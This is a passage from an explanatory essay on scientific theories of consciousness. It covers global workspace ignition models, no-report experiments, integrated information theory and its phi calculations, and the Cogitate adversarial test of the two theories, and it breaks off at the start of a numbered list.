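
Channels close at a rate that depends on the time constant τ, which differs between receptor types, and open faster when the neurons feeding them fire faster. The two types of excitatory receptor are AMPA, which acts fast, and NMDA, which acts slowly. The total input to a population is the sum of input from its own area, input from other areas, the stimulus, a constant background and random noise.

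The experimenters inject a weak current into the model's primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds and track the firing rate of every area over time. In the primary visual cortex, firing rises in proportion to the stimulus and soon falls back, in much the same way on every trial. In the prefrontal and parietal cortex, on some trials activity jumps to roughly 40 spikes per second at around 200 milliseconds and stays there, while on others it falls back to near its resting level. The two kinds of trial can have identical stimuli and differ only in the random noise, which supplies what the toy model lacked.

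Klatzmann and colleagues call the mechanism a dynamic bifurcation, meaning that the number of steady states changes as the stimulus comes and goes. They analysed it in a version of the model reduced to a single area. At rest the area has a low stable state, a high stable state and an unstable one between them, just as the single unit does. During the stimulus only the high state remains, and activity rises towards it. When the stimulus ends, the other two states return, and activity stays high if it has passed the unstable state and falls back to the low state if it has not.

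The model reproduces several findings from monkeys and people. The chance of detection rises along an S-shaped curve as the stimulus gets stronger. Across trials, activity clusters around one value at first, then splits into two clusters after about 100 milliseconds, as it does in people trying to detect faint sounds. The modellers built the model so that one prefrontal area had two stable states, so ignition in that area is an assumption. But about 17 areas turned out to behave this way because of the wiring.

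The most impressive success concerns the share of slow NMDA receptors among excitatory receptors. The model gave realistic ignition only when this share was larger in sensory areas than in higher ones. Much physiological work had suggested the reverse, although some anatomical studies of human brains had not. Klatzmann and colleagues checked receptor densities in 109 regions of macaque cortex and found that the share fell steadily from sensory areas to higher ones (a correlation of −0.81), as the model required.

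This is good evidence about how a cortex could ignite. The paper rightly treats whether ignition is conscious access as a separate question. It defines a trial as "detected" if the prefrontal area is still firing late in the trial. It adds that if workspace theory were wrong, the model would still explain the activity but would no longer describe conscious access. It also says that conscious access without ignition, or ignition without conscious access, would refute the theory.

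Other mechanisms can match the behaviour too. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025) presents a model in which bursts of spikes, triggered in the dendrites of deep cortical neurons with help from the thalamus, separate hits from misses. The model reproduces results from experiments in which mice detect the movement of a whisker. If two quite different models yield the same hits and misses, a fit to detection data cannot show which mechanism the brain uses, let alone which one goes with experience.

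### Experiments without report

For years the P3b was workspace theorists' main sign of ignition in people. It is a positive wave, recorded by electrodes on the scalp from about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. It is large when people report seeing something and small or absent when they report seeing nothing. But the wave might reflect a consequence of seeing, such as preparing the report, a problem known as the report confound.

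Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*. They showed people pictures of animals and objects, using masks to make the pictures either visible or invisible. In one condition people reported what they saw, and in the other they only looked. Visible pictures produced a strong P3b when people reported, and essentially none when they did not. The pictures were just as visible in both conditions, so the P3b cannot be necessary for seeing. Pitts and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about the P3 wave and gamma activity in their 2014 study, which varied whether a shape mattered for the task.

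The P3 wave is not sufficient for conscious perception either. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings from inside the brains of 13 patients who were shown letters, some of them subliminally. The subliminal letters also produced a P3, but it peaked earlier, ended sooner and did not appear in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

*Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) combined scalp recordings, brain scans and electrodes in the thalamus to find which signals remain when people don't report what they see. The remaining signals were early and brief, and included changes across widespread cortical and subcortical networks and a negative wave that often accompanies visual awareness. The late, long-lasting signals, including the P3, depended on report. This result is awkward for workspace theory, which predicts that conscious access goes with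 late, sustained activity.

Stockart and colleagues ran a stricter test on 29 patients with electrodes in the brain. They trained a decoder to tell seen faces from unseen ones while patients pressed a button. They applied it while the patients only watched faces of two strengths, assuming that patients would see the stronger faces more often. The decoder could distinguish the two strengths using activity in the ventral visual cortex, but not activity in the frontal or parietal cortex.

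Results from hearing are more favorable to the workspace theory. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, played sounds near the threshold of hearing. The same sound led to late sustained activity on some trials and none on others, even when people listened without a task. This split also predicted what listeners said was on their minds when the experimenters stopped them at random moments. The networks were largely the same as with explicit report, apart from some frontal ones. However, listeners who know they may be questioned might keep the last sound in mind, which is part of what experiments without report are meant to prevent.

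A defender of the theory can fairly say that these experiments refute the P3b as a marker but do not refute ignition. Scalp waves are an indirect measure, and a brief ignition in a small set of prefrontal neurons might not show up in them. Stockart and colleagues note that recordings in monkeys show prefrontal activity without report that scans and scalp electrodes miss. But with this defence, the theory loses its most convenient test. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene still commits the theory to prefrontal ignition, and to a complete prefrontal code for the conscious content, even without report. A large experiment published in 2025 did not find the ignition that the theory predicted when a picture disappears.

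### Which output is the experience?

The Klatzmann model produces a brief response in the visual cortex, a late jump in frontal and parietal activity, feedback from those areas to lower ones, and a record of which trials count as detections. Nothing in the equations marks any of these as the experience. Workspace theorists identify the experience with the late jump because that is when information becomes available to the rest of the network.

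The neuroscientist Victor Lamme and the philosopher Ned Block suggest instead that the "preconscious" state, in which sensory activity is strong but there is no ignition, is already a form of experience that the person cannot report. This view fits the early, brief signals that remain without report about as well as a short-lived ignition does. Lamme and Block could agree with workspace theorists on every result of a simulation and still disagree about when the simulated animal starts to see.

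Workspace theorists reply that the question assumes something extra that needs explaining. The data for a science of consciousness are people's reports, their behaviour and recordings of their brains. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020) describe this functionalist position in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* and associate it above all with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When someone claims to experience a shade of blue, the neuroscientist's job is to find the mechanism that leads the person to say so, not to find how a brain process could cause a feeling of blue. In his 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, Dehaene predicted that the hard problem would evaporate as experiments and simulations educated people's intuitions, as the idea of a special life force once did. On this view, a model that reproduces the threshold, the blink and the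 report leaves nothing more to explain.

This reply has two strengths. No experiment could detect an experience that made no difference to anything a person could say or do. And if broadcast and experience are the same thing, it makes no sense to ask for a mechanism that leads from one to the other, any more than it does to ask for one that leads from H2O to water. Chalmers had answered the comparison with life in his 1995 paper. People who believed in a life force doubted that physical processes could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, and the doubt went away once biologists explained those functions. In his view, explaining the brain's functions does not remove the doubt about experience in the same way. Critics add that the theory then states a law linking broadcast to experience without explaining why it holds.

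If nothing beyond access needs a mechanism, then anything with the right kind of access is conscious, a consequence that defenders of this reply tend to avoid. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) discusses an example in which two peripheral neurons connect to a small recurrent network. This meets the functional description of a workspace, yet workspace theorists generally resist calling such networks conscious. Albantakis considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or complexity merely to avoid the conclusion. She works on a rival theory that accepts consciousness in simple systems, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that theory. Dehaene says that machines could be conscious, and he distinguishes broadcast from a further level at which a system monitors its own knowledge and errors. But he has not said how large or how flexible a workspace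 must be before there is something it is like to be one.

A further question is why one ignition goes with seeing green and another with seeing blue. Dehaene answers that the set of active workspace neurons defines the conscious content. Experimenters can use this to decide where to look, and could test it with a decoder. But in the Stroop network, the units for green ink and blue ink differ only in their connections, chiefly in which name they lead to. The simulation would run exactly as before if the two labels were swapped throughout, so the model does not explain why either unit should go with the look of one colour rather than the other.

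## Integrated information theory and the claim of identity

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi thinks that a system's connections determine how its experience feels, which is the kind of link the Stroop simulation lacked. In his integrated information theory (IIT), he starts with experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to match it. He thinks most theorists are wrong to start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. He concludes that an experience is identical with a structure of causes and effects inside the system.

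Tononi proposed the first version of the theory in 2004. The identity claim was already part of version 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) presented the current version, 4.0, in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

### From experience to physical requirements

Integrated information theory starts from the existence of experience, which nobody can coherently doubt, because doubting is itself an experience. Tononi and his colleagues then list five properties, called axioms, that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. For each axiom they propose a postulate, a matching requirement on any physical system that has experiences. Their example of an experience is waking from dreamless sleep and seeing a white wall, a bed and one's own body.

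| Axiom | In the bedroom | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person who has it | Its parts must affect one another, and not only the outside world |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | Its present state must pick out one specific past state and one specific future state |
| Integration | The left side of the room is not a separate experience from the right | No way of splitting it into parts leaves its causal power intact |
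| Exclusion | It takes in the scene ahead but not the wall behind the head | One definite set of units counts, the one with the most integration |
| Composition | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of units inside it must have causes and effects of their own, and these must overlap |

The list leaves out space, the flow of time and the sense of self. Most experiences have these features, but Albantakis and colleagues think a person can conceive of an experience without them.

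In this theory, "causal" refers to the power that a system's parts have over one another, not to brain activity producing experience as a match produces a flame. For Tononi, a thing exists physically if it has cause–effect power, meaning that something can change its state and its state can change something else. Albantakis and colleagues contrast their view with attempts to show how matter "generates" consciousness. Of the five readings of area A, theirs is the identity reading, but they identify the experience with the full set of causes and effects that the neurons specify in their present state, rather than with the neurons or their activity. They call this set the cause–effect structure.

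This has the odd consequence that a silent neuron contributes to the structure if it could have fired, but contributes nothing if it cannot fire. Albantakis and colleagues calculated the effect in a network of five units. The total amount of structure fell a little when one unit switched off, but fell from about 22 to about 3 when the same unit was fixed in the off position. A recording of activity would look the same in both cases, since the unit is silent. The theory therefore predicts that two brains with identical activity could have different experiences, which neither the 40-hertz hypothesis nor workspace theory predicts.

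Many critics object to the step from axioms to postulates, which Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation rather than a proof. It isn't obvious that a unified experience needs a unified physical basis. A photograph of an uncut loaf can be stored in two halves on separate discs, and the loaf in the picture is still whole. If an experience is identical to the physical structure, the two must share their properties, and the inference holds. But the theorists set out to support that identity, and the axioms alone cannot establish it.

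Exclusion has drawn particular criticism. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, objected that Tononi gave no justification for it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are more sympathetic. They consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT’s Scientific Counter-Revolution*, argue more broadly that the theory needs its commitments about the nature of physical reality, which is very unusual for a theory in neuroscience.

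### Cutting a link between two units

To measure integration, the theorists "cut" connections within a system by replacing their signals with random noise. They then calculate how much less the system's present state constrains its own past and future.

Units A and B can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. Someone who did not know the present state would give that outcome a probability of 1/4, since the pair has four possible states. Knowing the present state raises the probability from 1/4 to 1, which amounts to log2(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits of information.

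Now cut the link from A to B. B receives noise, so its next state is a coin flip, and the probability that A will be off and B on falls from 1 to 1/2. The theory scores the loss like this:

loss = p × log2(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of the expected state in the intact system, and p_cut is its probability after the cut. The loss is 1 × log2(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Cutting the link from B to A also loses 1 bit, and cutting both links loses 2 bits. The theorists also calculate how well the present state determines the previous one, and they keep the smaller result. For this pair the two results are equal.

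In a one-way chain, B copies A but A receives nothing from B. Nothing in the pair determines A's next state, so we treat that state as a coin flip even when the links are intact.

| Link cut | Loss when the units copy each other | Loss in the one-way chain |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 bit | 0.5 bit |
| B to A | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both | 2 bits | 0.5 bit |

In the chain, B never influences A, so a cut that removes only B's influence on A changes nothing. A system's integration depends on the cut that changes it least, so the chain's integration is zero. According to the theory, the chain is therefore two things, and no experience belongs to the pair. The same holds for a network of any size in which signals travel only one way, because some cut will always change nothing.

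A cut through many links usually causes a greater loss than a cut through one, so the losses must be adjusted before they can identify the weakest point. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) divides each loss by the largest loss that such a cut could cause, which equals the number of possible connections it severs. For the two units that copy each other, every cut then gives a loss of 1 bit per link. The tie-breaking rule selects the cut with the greatest total loss, so the pair's official integration, written φs, is 2.

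The p at the front of the formula lowers the result for unreliable systems. If each unit copies the other correctly only 90% of the time, the expected next state has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cutting one link lowers this to 0.45, and the loss is 0.81 × log2(0.81 / 0.45), or about 0.69 bits, instead of the 1 bit lost when copying is perfect. Weak connections between groups also reduce integration. Marshall and colleagues compared networks of four units and found that integration was about 48% of the information that the whole network specified when the units were evenly connected, but about 21% when they formed two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them.

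To apply exclusion, the theorists calculate φs for every overlapping set of units, and only the set with the highest value counts as conscious. In one of their six-unit networks, the full set scored 0.15 and a group of four units inside it scored 0.27, so the four would have an experience and the six together would not. Albantakis and colleagues suspect that densely interconnected regions towards the back of the cortex may form the highest-scoring set in the brain, excluding other regions. Workspace theorists give the prefrontal cortex a central role, and this disagreement is one reason researchers set up an experiment to test the two theories against each other. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience. Integrated information theory attributes this to the cerebellum's wiring, which is mostly one-way and divided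 into separate modules.

φs identifies which units count, and the cause–effect structure determines what the experience is like. The theorists go through every group of units in the winning set and list those whose causes and effects cannot be broken down into the causes and effects of smaller groups. They call these distinctions and the overlaps between them relations. The pair's structure is tiny, with A's present state fixing what B was and will be, and B's state doing the same for A. Adding up the integration of all the distinctions and relations gives Φ, the proposed quantity of consciousness.

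Φ depends heavily on wiring. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 7.65 for six units connected in a ring, each copying the one before it. The value was low because only single units, not combinations of them, had causes and effects of their own. Six units with varied cross-connections had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

### Why space feels extended

One of the boldest uses of the theory so far is an explanation of why space feels the way it does. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, chose space because people can find structure in it by introspection. Attending to blue reveals no parts, but a person who looks at a dark sky can pick out any number of spots, here or there, large or small, whether or not a star marks them.

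Haun and Tononi argue that the sky feels extended because of how the spots in it relate to one another. Every spot overlaps itself. Every spot also partly overlaps others, and each overlap is itself a spot, a property they call connection. Two spots that partly overlap also combine into a larger spot, a property they call fusion. Finally, spots include smaller spots and lie within larger ones. Haun and Tononi derive other features of space from these relations. A spot's location is determined by all the larger spots that contain it, much as a postal address lists a street, a town and a country. The distance between two spots corresponds to the smallest spot that covers both.

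They then looked for a physical system whose causes and effects relate to one another in the same way. They simulated eight units in a line, all switched off, each with a strong connection to itself and weaker connections to its neighbours. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 had causes and effects that could not be broken down, which made them distinctions. Nearly all of these involved adjacent or nearly adjacent units, such as C, D and E. For example, CDE partly overlaps DEF, and both their overlap, DE, and their fusion, CDEF, are also distinctions. In all, 118 of the distinctions had the kind of connections that spots have.

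For comparison, Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections while keeping the same number of units and links. The scrambled network had more distinctions, 153, but none met all the conditions for extendedness. So the match depends on the wiring, and a large set of overlapping causes is not enough to produce it. Barrett and colleagues call this a notable achievement and add that no other major theory has an account of why space or time feels as it does. They also point out that the account does not require calculating Φ. In such simple networks, researchers can find the distinctions by checking which groups of units cannot be split without cutting a direct connection.

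The visual areas at the back of the cortex have a grid-like layout, with many sideways connections between neighbouring neurons. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, point to patients with damage there. After a severe stroke or the surgical removal of one occipital lobe, patients can lose half of experienced space, in both perception and imagination, without noticing that anything is missing. This fits the theory, but it also fits the ordinary view that these areas represent positions in the outside world, since someone who can no longer represent the left side might well not notice that it has gone.

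Other predictions separate the two views better. If the strength of the sideways connections changed while activity stayed the same, experienced space should warp. If some of those connections were lost, space should shrink without the person noticing. *Of maps and grids* (2021), a companion paper to Ellia and colleagues' article, compares two simulated systems, one with sideways connections and one without, that both move their gaze to a bright dot. They do this equally well, but the paper argues that explaining the eye movements does not explain why the dot appears at a place within an extended field. According to IIT, only the system with sideways connections has a structure that could account for this.

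The account has an awkward implication, because the grid in the simulation had a spatial structure even though it was entirely inactive. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Φ grows without limit as an inactive grid of logic gates gets larger, so a big enough grid would seem to be more conscious than a person. Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ need not mean a rich experience. An inactive grid never changes state, so it would have an unchanging experience of empty space, without even a sense of time. They admit that it may still seem counterintuitive for a grid to have any experience. They also accept that the theory makes consciousness, or a minimal precursor of it, nearly universal in matter. Critics, including the signatories of a letter that called the theory pseudoscience, have objected to this.

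The match between spots and distinctions is a real result, but it concerns only the pattern of experience. Intervals marked on a ruler also overlap, fuse and include one another, and nobody thinks the ruler experiences space. Tononi can answer that the intervals have no causal power over one another, and that a pattern is felt only when it consists of causes and effects within an integrated system, but this answer relies on the identity claim. The account also leaves the question about green and blue open, since Haun and Tononi do not cover colour and only suggest that small, tightly connected groups of neurons at each position in the grid might account for it.

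### Whether an identity needs explaining

Like the workspace theorists, Tononi can reply that if the structure is the experience, as H2O is water, no further link between them needs explaining. Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, give the most developed defence of identity as a way to interpret neural correlates. They are not committed to IIT, and hold that an experience is identical with its correct correlate, whatever that turns out to be.

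Polák and Marvan argue against researchers who say that neural correlates cause experience. A cause is distinct from its effect, so a neural process that causes a pain is not the pain. But a materialist has to say that some physical process also realises the pain, and this second process is the one researchers are looking for. C-fibre firing is an example of a cause. It regularly precedes some kinds of pain, but C-fibres carry signals to the spinal cord and are not in the brain areas where the pain arises. Polák and Marvan suggest that the true correlate is activity in a network that probably includes parts of the prefrontal and insular cortex. They argue that this activity cannot cause the pain, because causes and effects run from one neural event to the next. If the activity and the pain are identical, that explains why they always occur together.

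The argument depends on materialism, as they acknowledge. A dualist would reject the premise that the pain needs a physical process to realise it, and would accept one neural process and a basic law connecting it to the pain. The argument also does not fully exclude the constitutive reading, on which the neural activity is only part of what the experience consists of. It does show that a materialist should not say that the brain causes experience without explaining what the experience is made of.

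Even a successful defence of identity in general would not show which identity is true. Polák and Marvan identify an experience with a type of neural process. Tononi identifies it with a cause–effect structure, which he insists is distinct from the neurons that specify it. Dehaene identifies conscious experience with the global availability of information. At most one of these can be correct, and each theorist could reply that identities need no further explanation, so evidence has to decide between them.

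Chemists had such evidence for water, which they could weigh, boil and split into hydrogen and oxygen without assuming that it is H2O. The molecular account then explained the results. The neuroscientists Aaron Schurger and Michael Graziano object that nobody can do the same for experience, because nobody can measure it independently.

Ellia and colleagues have an answer, though they direct it at functionalists in general. They argue that each person has access to experience through introspection, and that reports count as evidence only because an experience lies behind them. They call it absurd to reason "I say it, so I must be seeing it". For the experience of space, introspection has provided a description that researchers can compare with a physical structure. This makes the identity more informative than "pain is the firing of C-fibres", which does nothing to explain why pain feels the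 way it does.

Haun and Tononi concede that people probably cannot introspect individual distinctions and relations. A person who attends to part of the sky highlights whole groups of them at once. The simulated line of eight units had more than 870,000 relations among trios of distinctions alone, and no one could check an experience against these one by one. Scientists can also introspect only their own experience, so they still depend on reports for everyone else's.

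The match also does not explain why any cause–effect structure should be felt. Tononi does not try to derive this, because he starts from the existence of experience. Barrett and colleagues describe his method as tackling the hard problem backwards. Someone who accepts the identity will see nothing left to explain, but Levine could still ask his question about the ripe apple, because he can imagine all the same causes and effects without the feeling. To persuade him, a theorist would have to show that what he imagines is impossible, or that being able to imagine something is no guide to whether it is possible.

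### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the dependence on reports to argue against the theory. They argued that experiments cannot support any theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure regardless of what the system does. Hanson and Walker (2020) summarise the reasoning in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, roughly as follows.

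1. According to IIT, a system with feedback can be conscious, and a system whose signals travel only one way cannot.
2. For any system with feedback, an engineer could in principle "unfold" the loops and build a one-way system with the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. Researchers infer whether a subject is conscious from its outputs, such as speech and button presses.
4. The two systems would therefore give researchers exactly the same evidence, although the theory counts one as conscious and the other as unconscious.

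If researchers trust the outputs, the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems. Otherwise, no experiment of the usual kind can test it.

Hanson and Walker designed two electronic circuits, one with feedback and one without, to run a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. The circuit without feedback needs no extra memory, which would have been a relevant difference between the two. Both circuits use three bits and pass through eight internal states that match one to one. They differ in how the three bits encode those states, and that is enough to give the circuit with feedback a Φ above zero and the one without a Φ of zero.

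Tononi and his colleagues do not dispute that such pairs exist. Albantakis and colleagues published a similar example with three networks that count eight coins. Each has three units and goes through an equivalent cycle of eight states. The first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64, while the third splits into three small systems. They conclude that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. They also accept that a digital computer could in principle perform every function of a conscious person and experience nothing, or almost nothing.

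Defenders of integrated information theory answer the charge that it is untestable by proposing that researchers first test it in people. Each of us knows that our own reports usually reflect experience, and can reasonably assume the same of others who look and act like us. If the theory passes, researchers can use it to judge cases in which reports are no guide, such as unresponsive patients, very different animals and machines. Trusting people's reports does not require trusting a machine's, just as a doctor who trusts patients' descriptions of pain need not trust a recording of the same words.

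Hanson and Walker argue that theorists are inconsistent if they accept reports in the laboratory and then reject them for the unfolded system. The charge seems too strong, because reports could be reliable in human beings and unreliable in systems built to imitate them. But this defence limits what can be tested. All human brains have feedback, so experiments on people cannot show whether experience requires feedback or whether evolution simply happened to use it to build a system that can do what people do. Human evidence is therefore least able to test the part of the theory that separates it most sharply from functionalism.

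Cerullo raises a related worry that does not depend on testing, using a thought experiment about "fading" and "dancing" qualia. Surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with parts that do the same jobs but have a different causal structure. The person behaves as before and gives the same descriptions of what they see, but on IIT their experience could fade away or change during the operation. Critics take this as a reason to reject the theory, because it separates people's experience too far from their beliefs about it. Tononi's followers can accept the result, since they already hold that systems with the same function can differ in experience.

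### The perturbational complexity index

The best-known evidence associated with the theory comes from a test for whether a person is conscious. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues reported in 2005 that the sleeping brain responds differently from the waking brain to a magnetic pulse. In such experiments, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head to activate a patch of cortex and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. In a conscious person, the response spreads to distant regions and differs from one electrode to the next. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays close to the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode.

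In 2013 researchers introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to quantify this difference. It measures how diverse the electrical response to the pulse is. Barrett and colleagues report that PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest. It can also help doctors assess patients with brain injuries who cannot speak or move in response to commands. The test avoids one weakness of bedside examinations because the patient does not have to do anything.

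PCI owes a good deal to IIT. Researchers disturb the brain and measure what follows, much as the theorists set a network's units to particular states on paper and work out what follows. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have developed PCI without some version of IIT. One would also expect a system that is integrated and has many possible states to produce a response that both spreads and varies.

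But PCI is only a proxy for Φ, just as a country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living. Ellia and colleagues describe such measures as empirical approximations inspired by Φ, but Barrett and colleagues reject the word "approximation" because an approximation has a known relation to the quantity it estimates. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's, for example, and physicists can calculate how much their predictions for a given rocket will differ. Barrett and colleagues judge that such measures capture at most two of the six properties that integrated information theory takes as fundamental, counting existence as the sixth. Changing one setting in a simulated network can also raise one proxy for Φ and lower another.

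Other theories fit the PCI results about as well. A workspace theorist would also expect a pulse to travel widely in a conscious brain, where distant areas exchange information, and to die out locally in an unconscious one. Barrett and colleagues add that the results support a "weak" form of IIT, on which integration and diversity help to explain consciousness in particular experiments, as much as the "strong" form, on which consciousness is identical to integrated information everywhere. Cerullo had made a similar complaint in 2015, when he invented a deliberately trivial theory of consciousness and argued that it explained the evidence for IIT equally well.

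A measure can be reliable even if it rests on a mistaken theory or on none. Mercury thermometers worked well when many scientists thought that heat was a fluid. Researchers checked PCI against states in which they already had good reason to call people conscious or unconscious. Its success shows that it tracks those judgements, but does not show what experience is.

Calculating Φ itself for a brain would be a more direct test, but at present nobody can do it. Part of the difficulty is size, since even six units allow 63 possible distinctions and more than nine quintillion possible relations among them. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units, and they are working on approximations.

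Barrett and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because Φ has no defined value for a brain. The formulas require the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone. At the scales on which scientists usually model brains, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the calculation has no unique answer. The theory also requires a search through every possible way of dividing the brain into units and time steps, and no one has worked out how to do this. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether theorists can repair the mathematics. Anyone who does will also have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms equally well.

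## The Cogitate test of two theories

Researchers cannot calculate Φ for a brain, and no scan shows directly whether information has become globally available. But Tononi and Dehaene have both predicted which parts of the cortex should be active while a person consciously sees something, when, and for how long, and experimenters can test these predictions. In 2018 the Cogitate Consortium began planning an experiment that supporters of both theories would accept as a test. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Nature, 2025) that at least one important prediction of each theory failed. Theorists on both sides kept their central claims.

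### Designing an experiment with both sides

According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the project grew out of a weekend workshop in Seattle that Koch hosted with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, with Dehaene and Tononi taking part. The foundation wanted an adversarial collaboration, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for an experiment that scientists with opposing views design together. The psychologists Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the work, and Kahneman advised them. He warned that adversaries rarely change their minds, and that when a result goes against them "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it.

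To make that harder, the theorists committed to predictions and criteria for passing and failing before the main analysis. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol four months before the consortium announced any results. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

Participants watched a series of pictures, each clearly visible in the centre of a screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures showed faces, objects, letters or meaningless letter-like symbols. Each category had 20 items, and each item could face forwards, left or right. Before each block of trials the experimenters named two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object, and participants pressed a button when either appeared. The other faces and objects in that block were relevant to the task because participants had to check them, while the letters and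 symbols were irrelevant. In other blocks these roles were reversed. The researchers could study responses to pictures that people saw but had no reason to judge or report, which reduces the report confound.

Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and is good at showing where activity occurs. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields and is good at showing when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes locate and time activity precisely, but only where surgeons happened to place them. For MRI and MEG, the researchers developed their methods on a third of the usable data and ran the final tests on the rest, which came from 73 people for MRI and 65 for MEG.

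The experiment did not use the contrastive method, because it had no unseen pictures to compare with the seen ones. Ferrante and colleagues justify this by arguing that if a theory says some kind of activity is necessary for conscious seeing, that activity should occur whenever people plainly see something, so its absence counts against the theory. Its presence is much weaker evidence for the theory, because the visual system responds to pictures whether or not people consciously see them.

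### Three predictions and what happened to them

The table gives the predictions that the two sides agreed to test.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | Mainly towards the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well as the back |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back continues for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears |
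| Which areas communicate? | Areas selective for faces or objects stay in synchrony with early visual cortex throughout | The same areas link briefly with the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears |

On the first question, decoders could tell faces from objects using signals from either the back of the cortex or the prefrontal cortex. The researchers trained the decoders on pictures that were irrelevant to the task and tested them on relevant ones. Using electrodes inside the skull, decoding from the back of the cortex was more than 95% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and worked for about as long as the picture was shown. Decoding from the prefrontal cortex was about 70% accurate and worked only from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared.

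The theories fared differently when the decoders had to tell which way a face was turned, where chance was 33%. Decoders using signals from the back of the cortex were about 95% accurate with implanted electrodes and about 75% accurate with MEG, after the researchers averaged trials. Decoders using prefrontal signals could not tell the direction with implanted electrodes or MRI. They were 35% accurate with MEG, possibly because signal leaked from further back.

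Tononi's side had also predicted that adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the brain would not improve decoding. It didn't, and in some analyses it made decoding worse. For the orientation of faces, the data from implanted electrodes were about 1,200 times more probable if prefrontal signals did not help than if they did. This result doesn't distinguish between the theories, though, because Dehaene also expects the prefrontal cortex to broadcast content without adding to it.

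Workspace theory failed most clearly on the second question. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes analysed showed the response Dehaene had predicted, a burst when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Poor sensitivity probably doesn't explain this, since 123 of these electrodes did respond when pictures appeared, and the same analysis found the double response at 10 electrodes in visual areas. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with a double response, but its bursts came about 0.15 seconds after each change, earlier than predicted.

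Integrated information theory passed this test, but on the evidence of a small number of electrodes. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces did so, and most of the others responded at the start and then stopped. Information about whether a picture was a face or an object lasted, but information about which way a face was turned was weak and faded after half a second, even when the face remained for 1.5 seconds. The agreed rules required success with only one feature of the pictures, so the theory passed despite the fading orientation signal. The MEG data supported neither theory on this test.

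Both theories failed the third test on the planned measure, synchrony, which is whether oscillations in two areas keep a steady relation in time. Tononi's side had predicted synchrony in the gamma band for as long as a person sees the picture. The researchers found it only at lower frequencies, for less than 0.75 seconds, and most of it came from both areas responding to the same picture. They found no synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and face- or object-selective areas at the time Dehaene had predicted, at least with the implanted electrodes.

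The researchers then tried an unplanned measure, whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. By this measure, the prefrontal cortex did link up with face and object areas in the gamma band at the predicted time, whereas links with early visual cortex were brief. These results favour workspace theory, but they deserve less weight than a success on the planned measure, because the researchers turned to the new measure after they had found nothing with the planned one. This was also a poor test of integrated information theory, since only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

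The consortium declined to name a winner. Rony Hirschhorn, a member, told the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks (2025) that "both theories have some homework to do".

### How a theory survives a failed prediction

Dehaene's central claim is that an experience consists in information becoming globally available. That claim alone implies nothing about what an electrode will record when a picture vanishes. He needed further assumptions to derive the prediction that failed.

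1. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it globally.
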